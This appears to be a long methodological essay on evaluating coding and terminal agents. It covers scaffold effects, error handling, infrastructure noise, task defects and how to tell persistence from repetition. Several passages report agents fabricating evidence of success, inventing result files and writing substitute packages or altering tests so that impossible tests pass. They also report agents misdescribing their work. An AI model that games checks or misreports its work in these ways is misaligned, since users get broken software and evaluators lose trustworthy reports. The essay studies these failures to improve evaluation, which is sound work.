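| Model | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, disguised | Actions, original | Actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
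| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Of the changes that Chen and colleagues tested separately on the other three models, the new names lowered pass rates the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the report lowered them by at most 2.0 points. Chen and colleagues also broke down the actions of two models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that more than 80% of the additional actions were for exploring the repository, not editing or testing. In the Django example, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, and produced the same patch both times.

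The disguise might have made the code harder to understand, since "ledger" is a poor name for a database query. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 17.3% of them, or about 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. A loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which could easily go undetected in a test of this size. The number of actions is stronger evidence, because it rose by 8% on the new tasks and 76% on Verified. The disguise therefore adds far more work where the agent could have known the originals.

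The agents kept most of their pass rate when the repositories were disguised, so they can search. But a benchmark built on famous repositories overstates how quickly they will navigate a company's private code and, to a lesser extent, how often they will succeed.

An evaluator can look for remembered paths by counting the files an agent opens before their paths have appeared in the task or in any output. Some of these paths will be sensible guesses, such as `README.md`, and the agent is either remembering or inventing the rest. Opening files this way often works in a public repository, which makes the agent look efficient, but it is more likely to produce `No such file or directory` in a private one.

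## Persistence, repetition and giving up

After reading `No such file or directory`, an agent can search somewhere else, try the same path again or stop. The right choice depends on whether the file exists and on what the agent has already tried.

Persistence is productive if, after a failure, the agent gathers new evidence or tries a new approach, even if that fails too. Otherwise it is only repeating itself. An agent is justified in stopping if it has good reason to believe that no permitted route remains and it reports what is blocking it. It gives up early if it stops while an ordinary next step is available. This can happen even on an impossible task, if the agent quits before it has any reason to think the task is impossible.

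### Why run length is a poor guide

Failed runs tend to be long. On SWE-bench Lite, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that OpenHands and SWE-agent took about 20 more steps when they failed than when they succeeded, and that Prometheus took 49 more. This might suggest that long runs are a sign of agents repeating steps without making progress.

But hard tasks lead to long runs whether or not the agent succeeds, and the pattern reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The better agents may simply take more steps.

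Two runs on the same task each took 32 steps. Kimi K2 in the CodeSweep scaffold explored the code, tried several patches that failed, and then got a test to pass. GPT-4 in SWE-agent started patching at the first step and kept alternating between patches and failed checks until the run ended.

How a run ended explains only a little about why it failed. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, a Qwen model used up its budget in 37.3% of attempts, and its failed attempts lasted 48.5 minutes on average. Anthropic's Haiku never ran out of budget, and its failed attempts averaged 7.7 minutes. Haiku may have given up early or mistakenly treated the task as finished.

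### Two runs of 30 steps

Suppose two agents have to get a Python project's tests running within 30 steps. The project needs `psycopg2`, a library for connecting to PostgreSQL databases. At step 4, each agent tries to install it and learns that a program called `pg_config` is missing.

Agent A looks for the system package that contains `pg_config`. It can't reach the package server, tries once more in case the problem is temporary, and moves on. Next it tries to install a precompiled version of the library, which doesn't need `pg_config`, but none exists for the installed version of Python. It then finds an older Python on the machine, for which a precompiled version exists. Agent A is installing the project's other libraries when it reaches the limit.

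Agent B updates `pip`, Python's package installer, and tries again. At step 7, it adds an option that makes `pip` ignore its cache. For the remaining 23 steps, it alternates between running the command with and without this option, and gets the same error every time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 30 | 30 |
| Result | Failed | Failed |
| Failed commands | 7 | 26 |
| Exact repeats of a failed command | 1 | 24 |
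| Distinct approaches | 4 | 1 |
| Steps since new information, at the end | 0 | 23 |

Agents A and B have the same pass rate and run length. Agent A might finish the task with ten more steps, but there is no sign in Agent B's run that it would use them any differently from the steps it already took.

### What to count instead

An evaluator can take the first three counts below from any run. The last two also require knowing whether the task has a solution.

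| Count | Definition |
|---|---|
| Exact repeats after an error | Failed commands identical to one that already failed in the same run |
| Distinct approaches | Different ways of getting past the obstacle, however many commands each one takes |
| Steps since new information | Steps since an output last revealed a fact or ruled out a cause |
| Early self-stops | Unsolved runs that the agent ended itself, on tasks known to be solvable |
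| Correct reports | Runs on tasks made unsolvable in which the agent stopped and named the real obstacle |

Exact repeats are the easiest kind of repetition to detect automatically. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports them as a share of all failed actions, and gives a second rate that ignores trivial differences such as the order of arguments. A program should compare each command with every earlier failed command, not just the one before it. Agent B never issued the same command twice in a row, so a search for consecutive repeats would find nothing.

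Repeating a command can be sensible if something has changed in the meantime, such as when an agent checks on a build. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts a step as repeated only if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Such steps occurred in 159 of 334 tasks from three text-based benchmarks. The agent failed 135 of those 159 tasks and solved the other 24.

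Someone has to judge which approaches are distinct. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes agents trying to open a file in an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another and never ran `file`, the command that would have identified the encoding. Each attempt used a different command but the same approach. Every failure still ruled out one encoding, so the third count would show slow progress where the second shows none.

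Evaluators should split early self-stops by what the agent said at the end. In DeployBench, most of the agents that stopped on their own and failed had reported success, so they hadn't given up in the ordinary sense. Even when an agent correctly reports success, evaluators should check its report against the trajectory. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds.

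The evaluator also needs good grounds for calling a task unsolvable. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) requires an explicit reason why the task is blocked and a demonstrated way to stop without doing harm. The failure of a weak agent is not enough. If the agent is allowed to repair whatever is in the way, the task is still solvable.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) automatically made tasks unsolvable. They had three models solve tasks with a fixed set of tools, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked a sample of 283 of the altered tasks and agreed that more than 94% could no longer be solved. The method depends on a fixed set of tools, which a shell does not have.

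### What agents do after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues studied what agents did after lock-in, the step after which no successful correction was observed. They sorted the failed runs by the behaviour that took up most of the remaining steps. "Wasted steps" are all the steps after lock-in, summed across the runs.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
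|---|---|---|---|
| Stops quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem wasted the most effort. It is the hardest behaviour to detect by counting, because an agent that tries five sensible repairs for a fault that doesn't exist will show few exact repeats and many distinct approaches. An evaluator has to compare the agent's diagnosis with the real cause to see what went wrong.

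Zhao and colleagues conclude that 82% of the failed runs continued without real progress. Their definition of lock-in almost guarantees this result, so the figures show how agents spend their time in runs that never recover, not how often continuing helps. The figures probably also understate repetition, because the researchers excluded runs that timed out, and an agent stuck in a loop is especially likely to time out.

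Fabricated success was more common than the table suggests. It was the main behaviour in only 15% of failed runs, but it occurred at some point in 26%. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that agents fabricate because they can't recover. The timing doesn't establish that. An agent that stops repairing a fault and starts inventing evidence makes no further corrections, which would by itself put lock-in at about that step. Either way, a claim of success late in a run needs independent verification.

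### From GPT-4 to newer models

METR made an early comparison of these behaviours in its time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It took random samples of failed runs by GPT-4 1106 (from November 2023) and o1, and gave each run a single label.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
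| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

METR reads the drop in repetition as evidence that models had become better at adapting to their mistakes. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but the scaffold may have contributed, since an agent that has to consider alternatives at every step is less likely to get stuck in a loop. GPT-4's scaffold generated one command at a time, while o1's had the model propose six at each step, three of them deliberately departing from its plan, and then score them.

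The rise in abandonment is less certain. METR notes that o1's failures came from harder tasks, because it had solved more of the easy ones. The abandonment label also covers agents that submitted an answer without checking it, and some of those presumably treated the task as finished.

Small models still repeat failed actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026) reports that 31% of one small model's failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed. Instructing the model not to repeat them had no clear effect (a change of −17 points, with an interval from −44 to +12). When the software blocked the model from generating a failed action again, the rate fell to 8%.

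An agent stuck in a loop may still be able to propose other actions. *CANDID* (2026), on agents that operate desktop programs, describes one that kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty. When sampled again from the same point, the model could propose typing the address instead. Four fresh samples taken while agents were repeating themselves were all different in 47.7% of cases and all the same in 8.4%.

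Newer studies also test whether agents stop when they should. Cheng and colleagues had nine models judge whether a task was feasible before starting it. The models wrongly continued on between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of unsolvable tasks. This measures how well a model can read a list of tools, but an agent at a command line more often learns that it is blocked only after several attempts.

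*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) comes closer to that situation with a small experiment in a real shell. Two projects needed a package that the agent couldn't legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company's internal server. Their tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or changed the tests. With no added rules, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each made the tests pass in all 16 runs.

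Matter calls all of these runs cheating, which is a little harsh. The agents were told to make the tests pass, and nothing prohibited a substitute. The label also depends on the tests alone, so it covers even an agent that openly described what it had done. But some agents in an earlier trial were asked only to report whether the tests passed, and they built substitutes just as often.

### Budgets, reminders and ways to stop

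Matter's other conditions show how much apparent persistence depends on the setup. Each run had a 60-step limit that the agent didn't know about. When the prompt prohibited substitutes and told the agent to stop if it couldn't obtain a package, Qwen built a substitute in only three of 16 runs. In the other 13, it carried on until it reached the limit, although it could have ended the run at any time. Matter then added a tool for reporting problems and had the scaffold end the run as soon as the agent used it. With this change, 15 of the 16 runs ended with a report of failure, and none contained a substitute.

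An evaluator would call Qwen stubborn after seeing only the first condition, but sensible after seeing only the second. The second result was also partly inevitable, because the run ended automatically once an agent reported the problem, so the agent could not then build a substitute. The reporting tool alone had no effect because neither model ever used it.

Reminders can have the opposite effect. Repo2Run reminds the agent after every step to get the tests to pass. With the new rules and the reporting tool added to Repo2Run, Qwen still passed the impossible tests in 13 of 16 runs. When Matter also removed the reminder and replaced the main prompt, Qwen reported the problem in all 16. The reminder may well have been the cause, but Matter made both changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

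Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a message without a command. Codex ends the run, while Matter's scaffold ends it only after three such messages in a row. METR's paper shows a scaffold that automatically replied that the message contained no function call and asked for one in the next. The same attempt to stop would therefore count as a self-stop in Codex but not in METR's scaffold. *CANDID* makes stopping harder still by accepting the model's claim to be done only if several further samples agree.

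A scaffold can also limit how long an agent persists. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) have to stop if they repeat an action more than three times on the same page state, or produce three invalid actions in a row. This limits the number of repeats an evaluator can observe. As Bin and colleagues note, the scaffold also determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. If the record of a failed attempt has been dropped, the model may make the same attempt again because nothing in its context shows that it failed.

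If a budget ends every run at step 30, evaluators can't tell which agents would have given up at step 35. They should report the limit, whether the agent was told about it, any automatic messages, and the share of runs that ended for each reason, such as giving up or reaching the limit.

### What to reward

The case for rewarding persistence is that most obstacles at a command line can be overcome. Users want an agent that deals with missing programs, conflicting versions and dropped connections without asking for help each time. An agent also can't be sure that a task is impossible, so one that stops at the first plausible reason to give up will abandon work it could have finished.

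The argument for rewarding an accurate report of failure is that ordinary benchmarks give no credit for one. If every task is solvable, an agent loses nothing by guessing or by continuing to the limit, and Cheng and colleagues argue that current evaluations mainly reward this behaviour. But users pay for the useless steps, and if an agent fabricates a package to make the tests pass, they get software that doesn't work, with no warning. Persistence can also lead an agent to do things the user hasn't authorised.

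Giving agents a way to report problems does not necessarily make them complete fewer tasks. Matter cites an experiment by Gomez with eight models, in which a reporting tool and a written policy together reduced the share of runs in which agents cheated from 23.6% to 5.3%. Gomez found no detectable drop in task completion.

An evaluator should reward persistence when the agent has permission to make the repair, mistakes are easy to undo, and commands can remove the obstacle. Installing `poppler-utils` in a disposable container meets all three conditions. Reporting the problem is better when the agent needs a password, a licence or a decision that only the user can supply, or when another attempt could do damage. If the agent can't yet tell which situation it is in, it should investigate first, and an evaluator can fairly penalise it for stopping without doing so.

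A test that rewards both persistence and knowing when to stop needs solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks, and the agent shouldn't know which version it has. Scoring only the unsolvable ones would give full marks to an agent that always stops. This problem may affect the results from Cheng and colleagues. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were the least likely to continue on unsolvable tasks but also had the lowest success rates on the original tasks, at 51.1% and 50.1%, compared with 56.5% to 59.6% for the other seven models. They may have turned down some tasks they could have solved, but none of the study's four measures counts these separately.

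Matter did include a solvable project, and no agent reported a problem on it under any of the rules. But the agents set it up in every run, even without the rules, so it was probably too easy to make them give up. A project that agents usually complete only after several errors would better test whether the rules make them stop too soon.

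## Separating the agent's ability from the test setup

In Matter's experiment, Qwen3.5-Plus forced the tests to pass, but it reported failure once it had different instructions and a new way to stop. To measure how well a model handles errors, evaluators have to find out how much of the result comes from the scaffold, the error messages, the machine's limits and faults in the tasks.

### One model in three scaffolds

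The 21 combinations of model and scaffold that Zhao and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench had pass rates from 19% to 45%.

| Model | mini-SWE | OpenHands | Terminus 2 | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 33% | 31% | 33% | 2 |
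| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 31% | 29% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% | 21 |

The ranking of the models depends on the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Pro is last by eight points in mini-SWE but level with Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2, and GPT-5 is first in OpenHands but fifth in Terminus 2. The choice of scaffold changes the pass rate by about seven points, averaged over the seven models, while the choice of model changes it by about ten, averaged over the three scaffolds.

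With one run on each of 89 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so most of the rankings within a column mean little. Gemini's 21-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the table doesn't show why it occurs, because the three scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and display of output.

The kinds of error vary with the scaffold too. Misuse of available information caused 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures in OpenHands and 80% in Terminus 2, even though the model passed more tasks in Terminus 2. An evaluator who saw results from only one of these scaffolds could easily mistake its figure for a trait of the model.

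Epoch AI reports effects of similar size on SWE-bench Verified, where changing only the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also says that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, but the table doesn't show that pattern. Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder were among the weaker models, and their scores hardly changed.

Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent good enough for comparing models, but recommends a product such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. Using the same scaffold for every model may still favor some models over others, as Gemini's 19% suggests. Results from at least two scaffolds are a better basis for a claim about a model.

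The service that hosts the model can also affect the score. When Epoch AI asked open models the same science questions through different providers, some providers returned empty or truncated replies, and some refused requests because of rate limits. Epoch AI scored these as failures for the experiment, although it normally resolves such errors before publishing a result. In a command-line test, a reply that is cut off mid-command could look like the agent's own syntax error.

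### The same error in a different place

A scaffold also determines where an error appears in the conversation. It normally puts the output of a failed call in a tool message, separate from the user's messages. In November 2026, Woo and colleagues published three studies of what happens when the error appears elsewhere. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers' first study had 60 invented scenarios, such as looking up a flight or a parcel, each with a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable error. In half of the conversations, the error stayed in the tool message. In the other half, the researchers deleted the failed call and its error from the history and described both in a note added to the user's message. With each placement, they added either one sentence of guidance or none. For a transient error, the guidance was that repeating the call should work.

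The table shows how often two of the models took the correct next action.

| Model and error | Tool message | Tool message with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, transient | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, unrecoverable | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, transient | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unrecoverable | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

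When the error was left in the tool message, Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a transient error and always stopped after an unrecoverable one. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always called again after either. A test with only transient errors would rank Llama far ahead, and one with only unrecoverable errors would rank Qwen far ahead, even though each model probably just responded to every error the same way.

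The guidance reveals the correct action, so the columns with guidance show whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error. The guidance sentence is identical in both columns, but Qwen3-8B followed it after 8% of transient errors in one place and 100% in the other.

Llama-3.1-8B's failure to stop had little to do with wording. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when told not to call any tool again. When the researchers kept the failed call in the history and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

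The second study tested this arrangement on all 13 models with new scenarios. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when the error was in its usual place. It stopped after 2% when a note replaced the failed call, and after 100% when the call stayed and the same note followed it. An evaluator who replaced failed calls with notes to tidy the history would therefore have broken a behaviour that worked.

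Across all errors, keeping the failed call in the history raised the share of correct actions by 3.9 percentage points for the seven smaller models and 5.3 points for the six larger ones. Almost all of the gain came from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Without these two models, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse when the failed call was kept.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in real sessions of Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent, and tested one model from each group. With the history kept and a note added, both models took the correct action 34.4 percentage points more often than with the unchanged error. That comparison combines the effects of the note, the guidance and the position.

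Keeping the history rather than deleting it had a less certain effect in these sessions. The model from the smaller group gained 4.4 points, which chance could explain, and the other gained 12.2. If correct calls made alongside other calls don't count, the 12.2-point gain shrinks to 6.7 and is no longer statistically clear.

#### From single errors to whole tasks

For the third study, the researchers built the method into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine had to recognise and classify errors itself, then keep the failed call and add the note and guidance. The table gives pass rates on ToolMaze's simulated tools for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one of 32 billion and one of 70 billion.

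| Fault | 7–8B, notes off | 7–8B, notes on | 32–70B, notes off | 32–70B, notes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Temporary | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

Averaged over the two kinds of fault, the notes raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. The scoring somewhat favours the notes because they recommend the same actions that it requires. To pass, a model had to retry the failed tool if the fault was temporary and stop calling tools if it was permanent.

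The engine attached the correct guidance to only 29.8% of the errors and the wrong guidance to 3.9%. The researchers also tried software that was given the exact type of every fault and put the guidance in the tool message. This software scored 16.8 points higher than the engine with the smaller models and 18.5 points higher with the larger ones, although the tool message was the weaker position in the earlier studies. Identifying the fault correctly may therefore matter more than where the guidance appears.

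The notes had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, where scores changed by −1.1 and +0.5 points. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not alter the final state of a long task. The notes may also have had little room to help, because only a missing tool clearly affected the final state in Kraishan's runs, and the engine classifies a missing tool as ambiguous and adds no guidance.

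A small trial with Qwen Code comes closest to ordinary command-line work. Two Qwen3 models each attempted six tasks that involved fetching data from a service. When the service refused access, the agent without the notes reported the refusal in seven of 12 runs and invented a result file in five. With the notes, it reported the refusal in all 12 and invented no files. When the service failed temporarily, the notes raised Qwen3-32B's passes from three of six to all six, while Qwen3-8B's fell from three to two.

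These results don't show how much the leading models depend on the position of an error. All 13 models tested are open, come from three families and have at most 70 billion parameters. Most of the scenarios were invented, and the researchers always had the model choose its most likely next word, whereas many evaluations allow some randomness. The note also repeats a tool's output in a user message, which could give a malicious error message more authority than it should have. The practical lesson for comparing agents is to deliver errors to every agent in the same way and publish an example of what the model received.

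### Adding information to the environment

In *Aegis*, Song and colleagues changed the agents' environments without changing the agents. They examined 142 failed runs from five benchmarks and modified the existing tools to prevent the most common failures. They then tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 with the original and the modified tools.

Some of the modifications gave agents more information about their location, such as the `cd` command that returned the name of the new directory. Others did part of the task for the agent. A shop's search tool also returned the products sorted by price. An airline's booking tool checked whether a reservation could be changed, and a customer database calculated the average handling time as soon as the agent requested the cases.

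Pass rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 points, depending on the benchmark. The average gain was 11.8 points on the tasks that the researchers had studied while designing the changes. On the other tasks it was 7.0 points, or about 21 extra passes in 300 runs. The 7.0-point gain is the better estimate of what such changes would do elsewhere, although newer models may lose track of a directory less often than these did.

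The two sorts of change support different conclusions. If an agent passes after `cd` is changed to print the new directory, it could evidently handle the files and had only lost its place. But passing when the database does the arithmetic doesn't show that the agent can do it. Song and colleagues did find that models could perform the failed calculations when given only the relevant data, and they attribute the failures to the clutter of a long conversation. An agent has to work in that clutter, though, so the original environment was still testing an ability the agent needs.

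Removing one obstacle can also expose another, so the weaknesses a test finds depend on which obstacles stop the agent first. After the changes, GPT-4.1 no longer ran out of turns in the shop tasks, but it failed three of them by not following the user's instructions, a kind of failure that hadn't occurred there before.

### Memory, processors and time

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computers, its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the difference in scores to how the computers enforced limits on memory and processors.

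A container has one setting for how much memory the system guarantees it and another for how much it can use before the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure for each task, so a brief surge in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's computers allowed such surges.

When a program uses too much memory, the system may kill only that program. The agent then typically sees exit code 137 and can try a method that uses less memory. If the system kills the whole container instead, the run ends and the agent has no chance to recover, so it would be a mistake to count the run as poor recovery.

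To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. Three of the settings show the pattern.

| Allowance | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

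Raising the limits on memory and processing power to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but added few passes. Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits entirely cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the pass rate by almost four. Even if every prevented crash had become a pass, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from methods that need more memory or processing power than the tighter limits allowed.

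One such task, `bn-fit-modify`, involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, which exhausts a tight memory limit before the agent has written any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library and pass. The failures are fair if the memory limit was an intended part of the task and the agent could find out about it. If the limit came only from the evaluator's computers, the score mostly reflects which method a model tries first.

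The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 percentage points.

Anthropic recommends publishing the guaranteed resources and the kill limit for every task, and setting the limit far enough above the guaranteed amount to prevent accidental crashes, but not so far that scores rise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the setups are known to match. That seems right, but three points is too lenient when the limits were very different, because Anthropic's own experiment found a six-point spread.

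#### The eight-hour limit

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method to recalibrate version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that no longer affected the results. They gave agents eight hours for every task. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the limit on output tokens.

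Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the time or output limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting that allows it longer replies, so its score might be higher in a better-suited setup.

The longer limit makes sense for testing whether an agent can do the work at all. According to Justin Bauer, a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, tests of version 3.0 had shown that agents failed some tasks only because the budget was too small. But the pass rate is now an even worse measure of how efficiently an agent recovers. An agent that repeats one useless command for seven hours and then finds the answer gets the same score as one that finds it in ten minutes.

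The time limit may also affect the agent's choices. Agents in Terminal-Bench 3.0 were told how long they had, and an agent that knows it has eight hours may reasonably try a slow method it would otherwise avoid. Fable 5's higher score on version 4.0 therefore can't be attributed to one cause, especially as the maintainers also revised and removed tasks.

### Checking a suspected defect

Suppose agents keep failing a task because the installer can't find a package. The task may be hard, or it may be broken. An evaluator can find out as follows:

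1. Run the reference solution in a fresh environment, with the same limits and network access as the agent. If it fails, something is wrong with the task or the machine.
2. Reproduce the error by entering the agent's commands in another fresh environment. If the error doesn't appear, the fault may have been temporary, or the agent may have caused it earlier in the run.
3. Decide whether the agent could have fixed the error with permitted actions, such as using another package server or building the package from source. Try the likeliest of these.
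4. Repair the defect and nothing else. Check that the reference solution now passes and that doing nothing still fails.
5. Rerun the task for every agent in the comparison.

One successful run of the reference solution is weak evidence that the test setup works. Bauer ran the solutions for Terminal-Bench back to back and in parallel, and found failures that had not appeared in a single clean run. A solution can also suddenly stop working. Terminal-Bench (2025) gives the example of a task in version 1.0 that involved downloading a video from YouTube, whose protection against automated downloads kept changing.

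In the third step, a failure counts against the agent if a permitted repair exists, and is spurious otherwise. Bauer found a few tasks that had passed every earlier check but still couldn't be solved as written. In some, the verifier tested for something other than what the instructions specified, and in others the time limit was too short for the work.

The Terminal-Bench team found nine tasks in version 2.0 that were affected by changes in outside software and eight that had too few resources for at least one valid method. In the task `query-optimize`, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query but the tests expected the output of Spark SQL, so a skilled agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

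The fifth step should also rerun the agents that passed, because rerunning only the failures gives a second chance only to the agents that failed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a pass rate based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. A small rise after a repair may therefore be due to chance, so the evaluator should run the repaired task several times.

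#### A defect in the folder names

The coding-agent trial by Woo and colleagues initially produced a misleading result of this kind. In tasks with no planted fault, the agent's pass rate was 67 percentage points lower with the error notes than without them, which made the notes look very harmful.

The problem was the working folder's name, which contained Korean letters in the runs on the researchers' own engine. The model had to copy those letters into file paths. With the notes switched on, Qwen3-32B's commands broke off at the first Korean letter in 12 of 18 runs, and Qwen3-8B misspelt the path in 10 of 18. After the researchers renamed the folders and repeated the runs, the difference fell to eight points, well within the margin of error for so few tasks.

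Running the reference solution would probably not have revealed this defect, because an ordinary script can handle Korean letters. Reproducing the failed command would have revealed it, because the broken path was visible in the command.

Inference engines also caused spurious failures. Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of fault-free ToolMaze runs on the researchers' engine but only 24% on llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. On Loud/Quiet, llama.cpp couldn't interpret many of Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls, and two other engines rejected the model's conversation history. An evaluator who saw only the final scores could have blamed the model for all of these failures.

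### Counting the affected runs

Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks ten times and passes 60 of the 100 runs. Ten of the 40 failures come from a single task, which needs a package the agent cannot obtain through any permitted action. The evaluator can calculate the pass rate in three ways.

| Treatment of the ten runs | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
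| Exclude them | 60 / 90 | 66.7% |
| Repair the task and rerun it; seven pass | 67 / 100 | 67% |

The 60% figure accurately reflects what happened, but it understates the agent's ability because no agent could have passed those ten runs. Excluding those runs is quick, and it is the best option if nobody can repair the task, for instance because the company that supplied the package has closed.

Exclusion gives nearly the same result as repair here only because the agent does about as well on the repaired task as on the others. If it had passed one of the ten reruns, the pass rate after repair would be 61%, and exclusion would have overstated it by almost six points. Tasks that break may well be harder than average even when they work. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, so excluding them would have made the model look better than it was.

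Repair is therefore preferable where possible. The evaluator has to apply the chosen treatment to every agent in the comparison, and should look for defects in all agents' failures with equal care. Investigating only a favoured agent's failures would bias the comparison towards that agent. Reporting both 60% and 66.7%, with the number of excluded runs, lets readers judge how much the choice matters.

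The results from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much environment blockers could affect the pass rate. These blockers were the decisive error in 8.8% of the 1,184 failed runs, or about 104. The overall pass rate was 34.0%. If all 104 runs were impossible to pass, excluding them would raise the rate to 36.1%. If all of them would have passed after a repair, the rate would rise to 39.8%. The true effect is probably smaller, since these blockers can include obstacles that a task's author intended or that a better agent could have overcome.

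### When an agent repairs an accidental fault

An unplanned fault is harder to deal with when the agent can fix it using permitted actions. Suppose a library has changed since the task's author wrote the instructions, so the program no longer starts. One agent might read the error, find and install the last version that worked, and pass, while another gives up.

Evaluators have a good case for letting both results stand. The first agent showed an ability that users need, since libraries change on their machines too, and it did so on a problem that nobody had simplified for a test. If evaluators remove every such accident, their environments may become tidier than any real one, and their scores may overstate how well agents will do in real use.

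When a test environment breaks by accident, nobody controls which agents encounter the fault. A library that worked when one agent was tested in March may have broken by the time another was tested in June, and a third agent may have chosen a method that never used the library. The June agent could then score lower than the March agent without being any worse, which would mislead a company comparing the two. Nobody has checked how hard such a fault is to recover from, or whether it affects one task or nine, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

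This objection is decisive when the goal is to rank agents or track progress over time, and the maintainers should repair the task. The first agent's run is still worth reporting separately as an example of successful recovery, but it can't show that the agent recovers better than another that never faced the same problem.

If an accidental fault makes a good test, the evaluator can turn it into a planned one and give every agent both the broken and the working version. To keep the fault unchanged, the evaluator would need to save a copy of the package server as well as the container, so that an agent tested a year later finds the same packages. The Terminal-Bench team notes that tasks in version 2.0 changed despite fixed container images, because agents could reach the internet.

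## Analysing trajectories by program and by model

Evaluators have to find the runs affected by a defect before they can repair the defect or exclude those runs. One person can read ten trajectories in full, but when there are thousands, some longer than 10,000 words, people can read only a sample and software has to search the rest.

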